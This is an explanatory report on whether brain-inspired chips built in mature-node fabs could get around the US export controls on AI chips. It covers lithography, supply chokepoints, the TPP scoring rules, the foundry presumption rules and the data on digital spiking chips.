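# Brain-inspired chips from mature-node fabs and the chokepoints in AI chip supply

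## Older chip factories, brain-inspired chips and the case for a gap

A brain-inspired chip, or neuromorphic chip, is a processor that borrows from the nervous system. Its units may exchange brief pulses and sit idle in between, it may keep memory beside the circuits that compute, or it may calculate with continuous currents and voltages instead of ones and zeros. Universities and companies have produced such chips on manufacturing processes introduced between about 2000 and the early 2010s. The processors that train and run large AI models come from a few very advanced factories that rely on a few toolmakers, and the United States and its allies have used this small number of suppliers to limit China's access to AI hardware. If older factories could make brain-inspired chips that did the same work as those processors, the limits would have a gap.

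### How chipmakers build a chip

Chipmakers build chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that mostly measure 300 mm across. A factory, or fab, first forms the transistors, the switches that do the computing, in the surface of the silicon. It then adds the wiring that connects them, one metal layer above another, in a stage called the back end of line. Advanced chips have a single layer of transistors under more than a dozen layers of metal, according to Moore's article *The Node Is Nonsense* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2020). Certain memory devices fit between the metal layers, so a fab can add them without changing the ordinary transistors below.

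To pattern each layer of a chip, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a machine called a scanner projects an image of the circuit onto it repeatedly until a grid of identical chips covers the wafer. Engineers then measure how well the image lines up with the layer below. If the error is within a few nanometres, they etch the pattern permanently; if not, they can strip the film and start over. *Litho World & Commerce*, by an industry veteran writing under the pseudonym Graphien, describes this cycle in detail. *The popularity of maturity* (Brunton, 2023), an article for the Dutch toolmaker ASML, reports that a top-end processor can have as many as 100 layers.

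### Node names and transistor types

The chip industry ranks its manufacturing processes by node, a name in nanometres such as "28 nm". Until the mid-1990s, the number matched both the gate length (the distance between the two ends of the transistor's switch) and half the spacing between neighbouring wires, which was about the same. Each new generation shrank both lengths by about 30%, so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

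The dimensions later stopped matching. Moore gives the example of the 130-nm node, whose transistors had 70-nm gates. In the industry's roadmap, neighbouring transistors' gates are 48 nm apart at the 5-nm node, and the wires are 36 nm apart. Node names now indicate relative transistor density, not the size of any one feature. The 7-nm node has roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

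The transistor also changed shape. In older, planar transistors, current flows through a flat channel in the silicon, and the gate that switches it lies on top. When the channel is very short, current leaks through even when the transistor is off. A FinFET raises the channel into a thin upright fin and wraps the gate around three of its sides, which gives the gate more control over the current. Intel made the change in 2011 at a node it called 22 nm, although the gates were 26 nm long, the fins 8 nm wide and half the wire spacing 40 nm.

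A mature node here means a process of 22 nm or above with planar transistors. This excludes Intel's 22-nm process, whose transistors aren't planar, but includes the planar 22-nm processes that some other manufacturers sell. FinFET processes from 16 nm to about 7 nm form a separate group. Fabs can run them with older lithography, but they are much harder to run than a 28-nm line. Some of the best-known brain-inspired chips are made with these FinFET processes.

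### Which light prints which layer

Lithography is the name for the printing step, and its limits follow from a formula of the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Rayleigh:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ lens size

Here k₁ is a factor for how much blur the process can tolerate. Shorter wavelengths and larger lenses print finer detail.

The oldest scanners still in wide use are dry deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of 193 to 365 nm. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists dry models that print features down to 110 nm, or down to 65 nm with 193-nm light. Immersion DUV, which ASML developed in 2003, also uses 193-nm light but puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which has the same effect as a larger lens. With a lens value of 1.35 and the lowest workable k₁, 0.27, the formula gives just under 39 nm, which matches the 38 nm limit that Graphien states. To print finer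 features, a fab must print one layer in several exposures, a costly practice called multi-patterning. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of 13.5 nm, and ASML's standard EUV machines resolve 13 nm in a single exposure.

Intel used dry machines down to its 45-nm node and immersion with double exposures at 32 and 22 nm, according to TechInsights' *Technology Roadmap Intel Processors* (2014). A mature fab therefore needs no EUV, though at 28 nm it does need immersion scanners. Even on a 3-nm chip, only a handful of critical layers use EUV and immersion machines handle most of the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Brunton quotes an ASML product manager who says dry machines handle the larger share of layers on advanced chips. The two accounts differ on which older tools handle the most layers, but agree that EUV has a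 small, indispensable part.

### The concentrated steps

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. The clearest example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it spent more than €6 billion over 17 years on the technology, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

Foundries manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and the market is concentrated, especially at the leading edge. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, held a record 72.5% of the market across all nodes in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4%. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry,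 Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share at about 90% for nodes of 10 nm and below in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. Processes of 7 nm and finer brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are two further chokepoints. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory can. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory stacks on one densely wired base. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that the US government extended its restrictions in December 2024 to HBM and to more of the equipment for making it and for advanced packaging. A brain-inspired chip that held all of a model's data in its own memory would need no HBM, so it might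 avoid these chokepoints as well as EUV.

Much of US policy relies on such steps. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) called controls on chipmaking equipment "the single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China.

### Three families of brain-inspired chip

An AI model consists largely of weights, numbers that it learns in training, and running it means multiplying inputs by those weights and adding up the results. A conventional processor stores the weights in separate memory. Fetching one 8-bit weight from memory outside the processing core often takes more than ten times as much energy as the multiplication, according to *Memory Wall is not gone* (Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu, 2026). All three families try to avoid using that energy.

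Digital spiking chips use ordinary digital logic, but their units send each other brief events, or spikes, only when they have something to pass on. Most of the circuits are idle at any moment, so larger and less efficient transistors might add little to energy use. Examples include IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the SpiNNaker chips, which began at the University of Manchester.

Analog chips compute with currents and voltages. The weights can stay inside the circuits that use them, which reduces the need for the small, fast transistors that move and process data in a digital chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives the example of filtering, which can take a couple of analog components where digital logic needs dozens of blocks. Analog designers also gain less from finer nodes, because they must redesign the circuit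 for each one and smaller components suffer more from noise, according to *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025). Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker project, writes in *Digital neuromorphic technology* (2023) that analog designs inherently use less energy, while digital designs have access to the most advanced nodes.

Memristor chips store weights as adjustable electrical resistances that persist without power. An array of memristors can multiply and add where the weights are stored, which engineers call in-memory computing. One memristor cell can hold several bits, whereas conventional on-chip memory (SRAM) uses six transistors per bit, so a memristor array may reach high density without small transistors. Memristors can also be built in the back end of line, the manufacturing stage that adds wiring above the transistors. Memristor chips overlap with the analog family, since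 most of them compute with analog currents.

*Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) estimates that an analog memristor design at 45 nm would take up only slightly more area than a digital equivalent scaled to 5 nm. Most of the extra area comes from amplifiers and comparators, which do not shrink with the memristors. The estimate is based on design rules for a small, specialised network, and nobody has made the chip.

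Other evidence goes against the idea that old transistors carry little penalty when most circuits sit idle. A digital chip can use one piece of logic for hundreds of artificial neurons in turn, but it cannot share memory this way, because each neuron needs its weights and state at all times. Yousefzadeh and colleagues find that memory therefore fills more than 80% of the die in recent digital brain-inspired chips, and it leaks current roughly in proportion to its area whether or not any neuron spikes. Much of this memory is also wasted. The first Loihi needed 16 chips to run MobileNet, an image-recognition network with 36 megabits of weights. Those chips had 4 gigabits of memory in total, and less than 1% of it held weights. In two less distributed designs, GrAI VIP and Speck, the share is 27 to 30%.

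Laboratories have stored several bits in one memristor cell, but the memristor memories that foundries sell today mostly store one bit per cell, according to Katti and colleagues.

### Four measures of competitiveness

Whether a chip is competitive depends on the quantity by which its work is divided, where work means a given AI task done at a given accuracy. Makers often publish only peak operations per second, which allow a rougher comparison.

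- Work per joule determines battery life in a small device and the power supply that a data centre needs.
- Work per square millimetre determines how much silicon a task takes.
- Work per dollar counts the cost of making the hardware and of running it.
- Work per available wafer is what a country or company can get out of the wafers that its fabs can really spare, after defects and other customers have taken their part.

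A chip can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the comparison by Katti and colleagues, SpiNNaker2, a 22-nm chip, performs 6.4 trillion operations per joule, against 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor of the 5-nm class. But the H100 performs about 4.9 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, against about 0.5 trillion for SpiNNaker2. The H100's peak figure assumes a model in which half of the weights are zero. Without that assumption, both of the H100's results halve, which widens SpiNNaker2's lead on energy but still leaves SpiNNaker2 behind by a factor of more than four on speed per unit area.

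Older fabs' strongest advantage is cost. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that a wafer's cost per unit of area now rises faster than its transistor density, so moving to a finer node no longer makes each transistor cheaper. But mature wafers can be in short supply too. 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines ran full in the second quarter of 2026, while demand for power chips and early orders from television and PC makers tightened some mature capacity. A country that turned its mature fabs over to AI would take wafers away from cars and appliances.

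The importance of each measure also depends on where the chip is used. A drone or sensor runs a small model on very little power, so work per joule may be the only measure that matters. A data centre runs models with many billions of weights for many users at once, so all four matter. Memory figures from Yousefzadeh and colleagues give an idea of how far apart these uses are. The densest memory they plot on a 22-nm process, a magnetic type called MRAM, takes a little under 0.1 square micrometres per bit. At 0.1 square micrometres per bit, a billion 8-bit weights occupy 800 square millimetres, about the area of an H100, without any circuits for computation. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4, a model from 2023, at over a trillion weights, which would fill more than eleven wafers at that density. Reading MRAM also takes thousands of femtojoules per bit, compared with under 5 for the smallest and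 least dense kind of memory.

Katti and colleagues, who favour brain-inspired chips, expect them to be used in small devices and robots in the near term. They think racks of these chips are unlikely to sit alongside Nvidia's processors any time soon, because the hardware, the software and the means of serving many requests together are all missing. Most brain-inspired chips also run models already trained on conventional hardware. A gap for small devices would therefore differ from a gap for the large models that most concern regulators.

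### The argument for a gap

Popular accounts tend to treat the two as one. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* presented a memristor device from Peking University as 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia processors. A long read at Caixin Global (2025) made the strategic case that the United States leads in advanced nodes, that China has the resources to build very large computing platforms from less advanced chips, and that future gains will come from new designs as transistors stop shrinking. The argument has four premises.

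1. Fabs can make brain-inspired chips at mature nodes.
2. Chips from those nodes compete on AI work that matters.
3. Manufacturers can produce them in volume.
4. Export rules do not reach them.

The conclusion follows only if all of these claims are true of the same chip. A fast prototype, a cheap product and an unregulated design do not show a gap if they are three different devices.

The best-supported claim is that mature-node fabs can make brain-inspired chips. *BrainFreeze*, a paper on superconducting hardware, lists five large spiking systems. BrainScaleS and Neurogrid used a 180-nm process, SpiNNaker used 130 nm and TrueNorth used 28 nm. Only Loihi, at 14 nm, needed FinFETs. Some designers moved to finer nodes when they could. Loihi 2 is a 7-nm chip, and IBM built its HERMES memristor chip at 14 nm, so results from these chips are weak evidence of what a 28-nm fab could achieve. TrueNorth,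 SpiNNaker2 and the memristor chip NeuRRAM are better tests.

The case for a gap depends mainly on whether brain-inspired chips from older factories can perform competitively. The measured evidence comes from the digital spiking chips and the two memristor chips, while the boldest claim concerns the Peking University device. Groq's processor, a conventional 14 nm digital chip that keeps a model's weights in its own memory, is a useful comparison because it shows how much silicon this approach needs for a large model.

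*Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) reports that digital brain-inspired chips already ship as products, while the most advanced memristor prototype for event-driven cameras has 1,024 cells. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* places fully analog designs of this kind at level 4 to 5 on the nine-step technology readiness scale, between a laboratory demonstration and a working prototype, because resistances drift and vary from one device to the next. The same paper cites an estimate of $28 million for the whole neuromorphic market in 2024, about as much as TSMC took in every hour and a half in the second quarter of 2026. TetraMem, a start-up bringing memristors into commercial foundries, is the most direct test of whether production can grow.

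A buyer shut out of advanced chips would also compare brain-inspired chips with the alternatives. Sastry and colleagues expect restrictions to lead such buyers to use more lower-grade chips and, over time, to turn to a supply chain free of US involvement. SMIC already makes conventional AI processors without EUV. If those processors can do more computation per wafer than any brain-inspired chip, a government has little reason to prefer the brain-inspired option, even if all four premises hold.

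The legal gap for brain-inspired chips is easy to overstate. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that existing AI governance frameworks suit static models with high computing needs and central training, and miss what is distinctive about neuromorphic systems. But brain-inspired chips probably still depend on the ordinary silicon supply chain in the short term, as Sastry and colleagues remark. US controls also apply to chipmaking tools and particular buyers, not just finished chips, so a fab could struggle to buy its next lithography scanner even if the slow 28-nm processors it makes pass every limit on chips.

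## What US chip rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the export controls on chips. It issued the first of the current series in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. Some of the controls restrict finished chips, mainly according to their speed. Others restrict the machines, parts and services supplied to factories that make advanced chips. A rule added in January 2025 sets out when foundries must treat a customer's design as a restricted AI chip. The rules for foundries depend mainly on the manufacturing process, so two equally slow chips can be treated differently if one has FinFETs and the other has planar transistors.

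An exporter of a covered item must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse. The outcome depends heavily on the destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups to help decide. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to these places or to companies based there, and a presumption of approval for the other countries where it required a licence.

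### Speed limits for finished chips

The US control list gives each type of goods a code, and the code for AI processors is 3A090. BIS rewrote this entry in October 2023, after learning that some chips below the original limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the entry in full. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

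TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). The formula includes a 2 because datasheets usually count each step as two operations. For most chips, TPP is therefore the advertised TOPS (trillions of operations per second) times the bit length of the longer of the two factors. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

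BIS adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score. It doesn't count the extra speed some processors gain by skipping zeros in a model's weights.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of certain silicon in square millimetres. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any one row of this table.

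| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside the table unless they reach 4,800 TPP. This matters for brain-inspired chips, most of which are meant for sensors, robots and other small devices. A separate paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package.

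### How brain-inspired chips fit the definition

An unusual architecture does not exempt a chip from 3A090. A BIS note to the entry lists the kinds of processor it includes, and alongside graphics processors and custom-made chips it names "neural processors" and "in-memory processors". The rules therefore cover such hardware by name, but they assess it with metrics taken from conventional processors. The complaint in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that existing frameworks miss neuromorphic systems is thus only partly true of export law.

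Entry 3A090 applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units", a term it does not define. Digital spiking chips clearly have such units. Most analog and memristor chips also contain digital circuits that route data and handle steps the analog part cannot do, but it is debatable whether those circuits count as processing units. A fully analog chip seems to fall outside the entry's opening words, although it may well be an "in-memory processor" as the note uses the term.

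The area used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made on processes with non-planar transistors, such as FinFETs. A designer therefore cannot lower an advanced chip's density score by adding cheap silicon from an older planar process. A wholly planar chip has no area to enter in the formula, and BIS does not explain how to treat that case. The natural reading is that the three rows with density thresholds do not apply to planar chips, which leaves only the plain limit of 4,800 TPP.

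Mature-node chips fall far below that limit because they are slow. SpiNNaker2, the 22-nm spiking chip, performs about 0.5 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. At that rate, a chip would need about 1,200 square millimetres to reach 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a scanner can print only about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, which sets the usual maximum chip size. 3A090 would cover any design fast enough to rival an AI processor, whatever its node.

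### Scoring an H100, HERMES and a spiking chip

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The chip measures roughly 800 square millimetres, so its performance density is just under 20, also more than three times the highest threshold.

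HERMES, IBM's 14-nm memristor chip, has a peak rate of 63.1 trillion operations per second. If BIS scored it at 8 bits, its TPP would be about 505, less than a third of the lowest threshold in the table and about 3% of the H100's score. The 8-bit figure is an assumption, because the formula takes bit length from the two numbers being multiplied, and a memristor chip represents one of them as an electrical resistance, which has no fixed number of bits.

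Spiking chips are harder to score. In a simple spiking design, a spike is either present or absent, so when one arrives, the receiving unit adds the connection's weight to its running total without multiplying. A hypothetical chip that can add 10 trillion 8-bit weights per second would score 2 × 10 × 8 = 160 if each addition counts as a full multiply-accumulate step, but zero if only actual multiplications count.

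A second difficulty is that TPP uses a chip's theoretical peak, which assumes that no unit is ever idle. A spiking chip's score could therefore be well above its actual speed. The chip might also do a useful task with fewer operations than a conventional chip, in which case the score would understate its value. The entry for 3A090 does not resolve these questions. The spiking chips built so far are slow enough that the method of calculating TPP probably does not change how the rules apply to them.

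### The older entries for neural hardware

Two entries on the US export control list cover neural hardware by name and are much older than the AI chip rules. Entry 3A001, for electronic components, includes "neural network integrated circuits". Entry 4A004, for unusual kinds of computer, includes "neural computers", described as devices that mimic one or more neurons and can change the weights and number of their connections based on earlier data. Both entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries on exports of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. Exporting the listed items to many destinations, including China, requires a licence on national security grounds.

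Neither entry sets a minimum speed or mentions a process node, so as written they cover a slow 28-nm brain-inspired chip that 3A090 does not. Their scope is less clear in practice because they were written when neural hardware was rare, and many ordinary phone processors now have a section for running neural networks. The description of a neural computer fits a chip that learns while it runs, such as Loihi, better than one that only uses weights trained elsewhere.

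Both entries were in force in January 2025, when BIS referred to them without revising them. It also pointed to subdivisions, 3A001.z and 4A004.z, for goods in the older entries that also meet the AI chip thresholds. A neural computer built around processors of the H100's class would belong in 4A004.z. The November 2026 rule amends other parts of the same list, and its official summary does not mention neural hardware.

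### Advanced-node factories and their tools

US controls on chip factories use the term "advanced-node integrated circuits" for three kinds of chip. Logic chips qualify if they are made on a 16/14-nm process or below, or if they have non-planar transistors at any node. Flash memory qualifies if it has at least 128 layers. DRAM, computers' ordinary working memory, qualifies if its cells are small enough or densely enough packed. The definition excludes planar 28-nm and 22-nm logic chips but includes HERMES and both generations of Loihi.

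The DRAM rules show how hard it is to base a law on node names. In 2022 BIS set the limit at "18 nm half-pitch", half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory array. In December 2024 it replaced the name with physical measurements from an industry roadmap: cells under 0.0019 square micrometres and a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS then found that memory sold as 18-nm had larger cells than the roadmap assumed, so the new wording missed some of it. In January 2025 it changed the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added a test for chips with more than 3,000 of the vertical connections used to stack memory.

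When a factory in China or another D:5 country makes advanced-node chips, the controls cover a wide range of goods for that factory and the support that American citizens and companies may give it. BIS has also put some factories on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. In January 2025 it extended some of those requirements to any factory that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM, even if it is not on the list.

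These restrictions depend on what a fab produces, so they don't apply to one that makes only planar 28-nm logic. But BIS also controls many machines by their technical capabilities, whatever the buyer plans to make. One test for lithography scanners is the smallest feature the machine can print, which BIS calculates using the Rayleigh formula with the factor k₁ fixed at 0.25.

An immersion scanner with a lens value of 1.35 has a result of about 36 nm, below the 45-nm limit. A dry scanner uses the same 193-nm light, but its lens value is below 1 because there is only air under the lens, so its result stays above 48 nm. The test therefore separates the immersion machines that a 28-nm fab needs from the dry machines that are enough for older nodes.

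The other test is overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Overlay matters most for multi-patterning, which depends on aligning repeated exposures. Entry 3B001 covers all EUV machines and immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less, and these need a licence for China. Immersion scanners with an error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm fall under entry 3B993, which has its own licence requirements and further ones for buyers on the Entity List and for certain uses. Less accurate immersion scanners fall under neither entry. BIS thus concentrates on the machines best suited to printing 7-nm-class chips, but those machines can also print 28-nm chips.

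The same two entries cover components specially designed for the scanners and several kinds of upgrade. These upgrades include equipment that raises a listed scanner's output by more than 1%, and add-ons that sharpen an immersion scanner's resolution and also improve its overlay enough to bring it within the limits. Entry 3B993 also covers some inspection, ion-implantation and heat-treatment equipment for 300-mm wafers. A mature-node fab that uses 300-mm wafers may therefore need licensed equipment even though none of its products count as advanced.

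### Foundries and their customers

A foundry may not know how fast its customers' chips will be. From October 2023, BIS warned foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. BIS later concluded that this warning was not enough. Chips with fewer transistors could exceed the 3A090 limits, and customers could misstate a design's performance. A packaging company could also build a modest-looking chip into a much faster product after the chip left the foundry. Some contracts stopped foundries from examining the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file.

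In January 2025 BIS therefore turned to properties that manufacturers can check for themselves. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can work out the number of transistors together with the company that packages the chip. Under the rule, BIS presumes that logic from a 16/14-nm process or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node, belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip needs a licence unless it can rebut the presumption. The rule offered three ways of doing so:

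- A chip designer with approved or authorised status states that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on an approved list confirms the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text has no figure for 2028. Manufacturers can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the process's transistor density. A 7-nm process fits roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so 30 billion transistors fill about 300 square millimetres, less than half the area of an H100.

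BIS initially named 33 approved designers and 24 approved packaging companies. Authorised status was for designers based in Taiwan or in certain other countries that cooperate with the US on export controls. Foundries had to report on these designers every three months. Since April 2026, designers have had to apply for full approval to get authorised status, which ends 180 days after they apply.

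The presumption applies to brain-inspired chips with FinFETs, however slow they are. A foundry that wants to export HERMES, which scores about 505 TPP, needs the same evidence as it would for a graphics processor. This requirement is easy to meet for the best-known designs, because IBM and Intel are approved designers and can vouch for their own chips. A start-up or university with a FinFET design would have more to prove. The presumption does not apply to SpiNNaker2 and TrueNorth, because they have planar transistors, but the speed limits in 3A090 still apply.

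BIS reasons that a product with fewer transistors than the limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. This reasoning is sound for conventional processors, which need more transistors to do more work at once, but less certain for memristor chips, which use memristors instead of transistors for part of their storage and arithmetic. The weakness is theoretical for now because no existing memristor chip comes close to the speed limits, but a much faster one could make transistor counts an unreliable way to identify advanced AI chips.

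### The November 2026 rule

BIS changed the controls again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule makes the foundry presumption harder to rebut and restricts what foreign data centres may do for Chinese customers. It also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the exporter files reports.

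이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer exempts a chip from the licence requirement if its designer is located in, or has a parent company based in, a country of concern such as China or Russia or one of the five newly restricted countries. Such a chip can leave the foundry without a licence only if the designer itself has approved or authorised status. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. According to 이, small chip designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes, and six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean.

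A Singapore start-up whose brain-inspired chip uses a FinFET process would now need approved or authorised status, or its foundry would need a licence. The same company would not face the presumption if the chip had a planar 28-nm design. The new rule therefore treats old and new processes more differently than before, even for chips of equal speed.

The data-centre controls reverse part of an older policy. In 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

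An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company that is based in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose parent is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as one. It also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Operators that provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it does not consider the same kind of threat.

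About 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, reach the threshold, while it would take about 23,800 HERMES chips. The control probably wouldn't apply to this hypothetical HERMES cluster, because it covers chips in 3A090 and related entries, and HERMES is too slow for those. BIS chose the threshold with training and running advanced models in mind, and nobody has shown that brain-inspired chips can do either at that scale.

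The rule also formally withdraws the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide but which BIS never enforced.

### Chips that stay in one country

All these controls depend on US jurisdiction over items being moved. BIS licenses exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, but only for items that fall under US law. If a Chinese company designs a brain-inspired chip, a Chinese foundry makes it and a Chinese customer uses it, the chip never crosses a border. No American firm sells it, and the foundry has no foreign customer to check.

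US law claims some power over such chips through the foreign direct product rules. These can cover a product made abroad if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. Since almost all advanced fabs use American tools, a fast AI chip made in China may need a US licence even for a sale inside China. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

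In practice, BIS can do little to stop the sale. Licensing works when a company in the chain follows American law or fears losing access to American goods, and a Chinese foundry that supplies Chinese customers with its government's support may do neither. BIS can put the companies on the Entity List, but that works mainly by cutting them off from foreign suppliers. The legal claim is also weaker for a slow chip from a mature node, because it falls below the 3A090 thresholds. Other restrictions might still apply if one of the companies is on the Entity List.

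The controls that matter for a purely domestic chip are therefore those on tools. BIS wrote that exceeding the chip thresholds is extremely difficult without American technology, software and tools. A 28-nm chip depends less on these, though some of the immersion scanners that can print it are controlled, as are their specially designed components. A country with many working 28-nm lines could go on making brain-inspired chips on them for years, but the controls would make it harder to add lines or replace worn-out scanners. Proposed further restrictions on immersion machines would make that harder still, and would also affect every other product of those lines.

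## TrueNorth, SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2, the digital spiking chips

The digital spiking chips directly test whether hardware that is idle most of the time can do without fine transistors. If it can, TrueNorth and SpiNNaker2, both made on mature nodes, should keep up on useful work with ordinary AI processors and with Loihi 2, which is made on a much finer node.

### How a spiking core works

A spiking chip has many small cores and a network that carries messages between them. Each core simulates a group of artificial neurons. Its SRAM holds the current state of every neuron in the group and the weights of the connections, or synapses, that lead to them. When a neuron elsewhere spikes, the core goes through four steps:

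1. A packet arrives with a number that identifies the neuron that spiked.
2. The core uses the number to find that neuron's connections in SRAM and reads their weights.
3. It adds each weight to the state of the neuron at the receiving end.
4. It compares the new states with a threshold. A neuron above the threshold sends a packet of its own, and its state returns to a resting value.

According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026), SpiNNaker2's cores typically wake once a millisecond, process the spikes that have arrived since the last step and then update their neurons.

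A common type of neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose state decays between spikes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, give its equations. With a resting value of zero, they reduce to:

U(t) = H(t − 1) + w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + …

H(t) = 0 if U(t) is above θ, and β × U(t) if it is not

Each s is 1 if that input has just spiked and 0 otherwise, each w is a weight, θ is the threshold, and β is a number below 1 that sets the leak. With a threshold of 1 and a β of 0.9, two spikes with weights 0.3 and 0.4 bring a resting neuron to 0.7, which decays to 0.63. A spike with weight 0.5 in the next step takes the neuron to 1.13, so it fires.

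These chips save energy because an input that does not spike needs no memory read or addition. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 also allow spikes that carry a number, which the core must multiply by each weight, as a conventional processor would.

Data movement and synchronization, as well as arithmetic, can slow such a chip down. *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026) estimates the length of a time step as the largest of five times: those for updating neurons, performing operations on weights, reading weights from memory, carrying traffic on the busiest link between cores, and keeping the cores in step. Its estimates had a correlation of at least 0.97 with measured run times. In a simple rectangular layout, traffic makes the run time grow faster than the size of the network layer, though better layouts avoid this. A larger model spread over more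 cores can therefore lose some of the benefit of nearby memory.

### The three chips in numbers

| | TrueNorth | SpiNNaker2 | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm, planar | 22 nm, planar | Intel 4, FinFET |
| Area (mm²) | 430 | 102 | 31 |
| Neurons | 1 million | about 150,000 | up to 1 million |
| Synapses | 256 million | set by software | up to 120 million |
| Power (W) | 0.065 | 0.24 to 2.2 | about 2.3 |
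| Operations per second | 26 billion (synaptic) | 1.8 billion (synaptic) or 4.6 trillion (8-bit) | about 34 trillion (calculated) |

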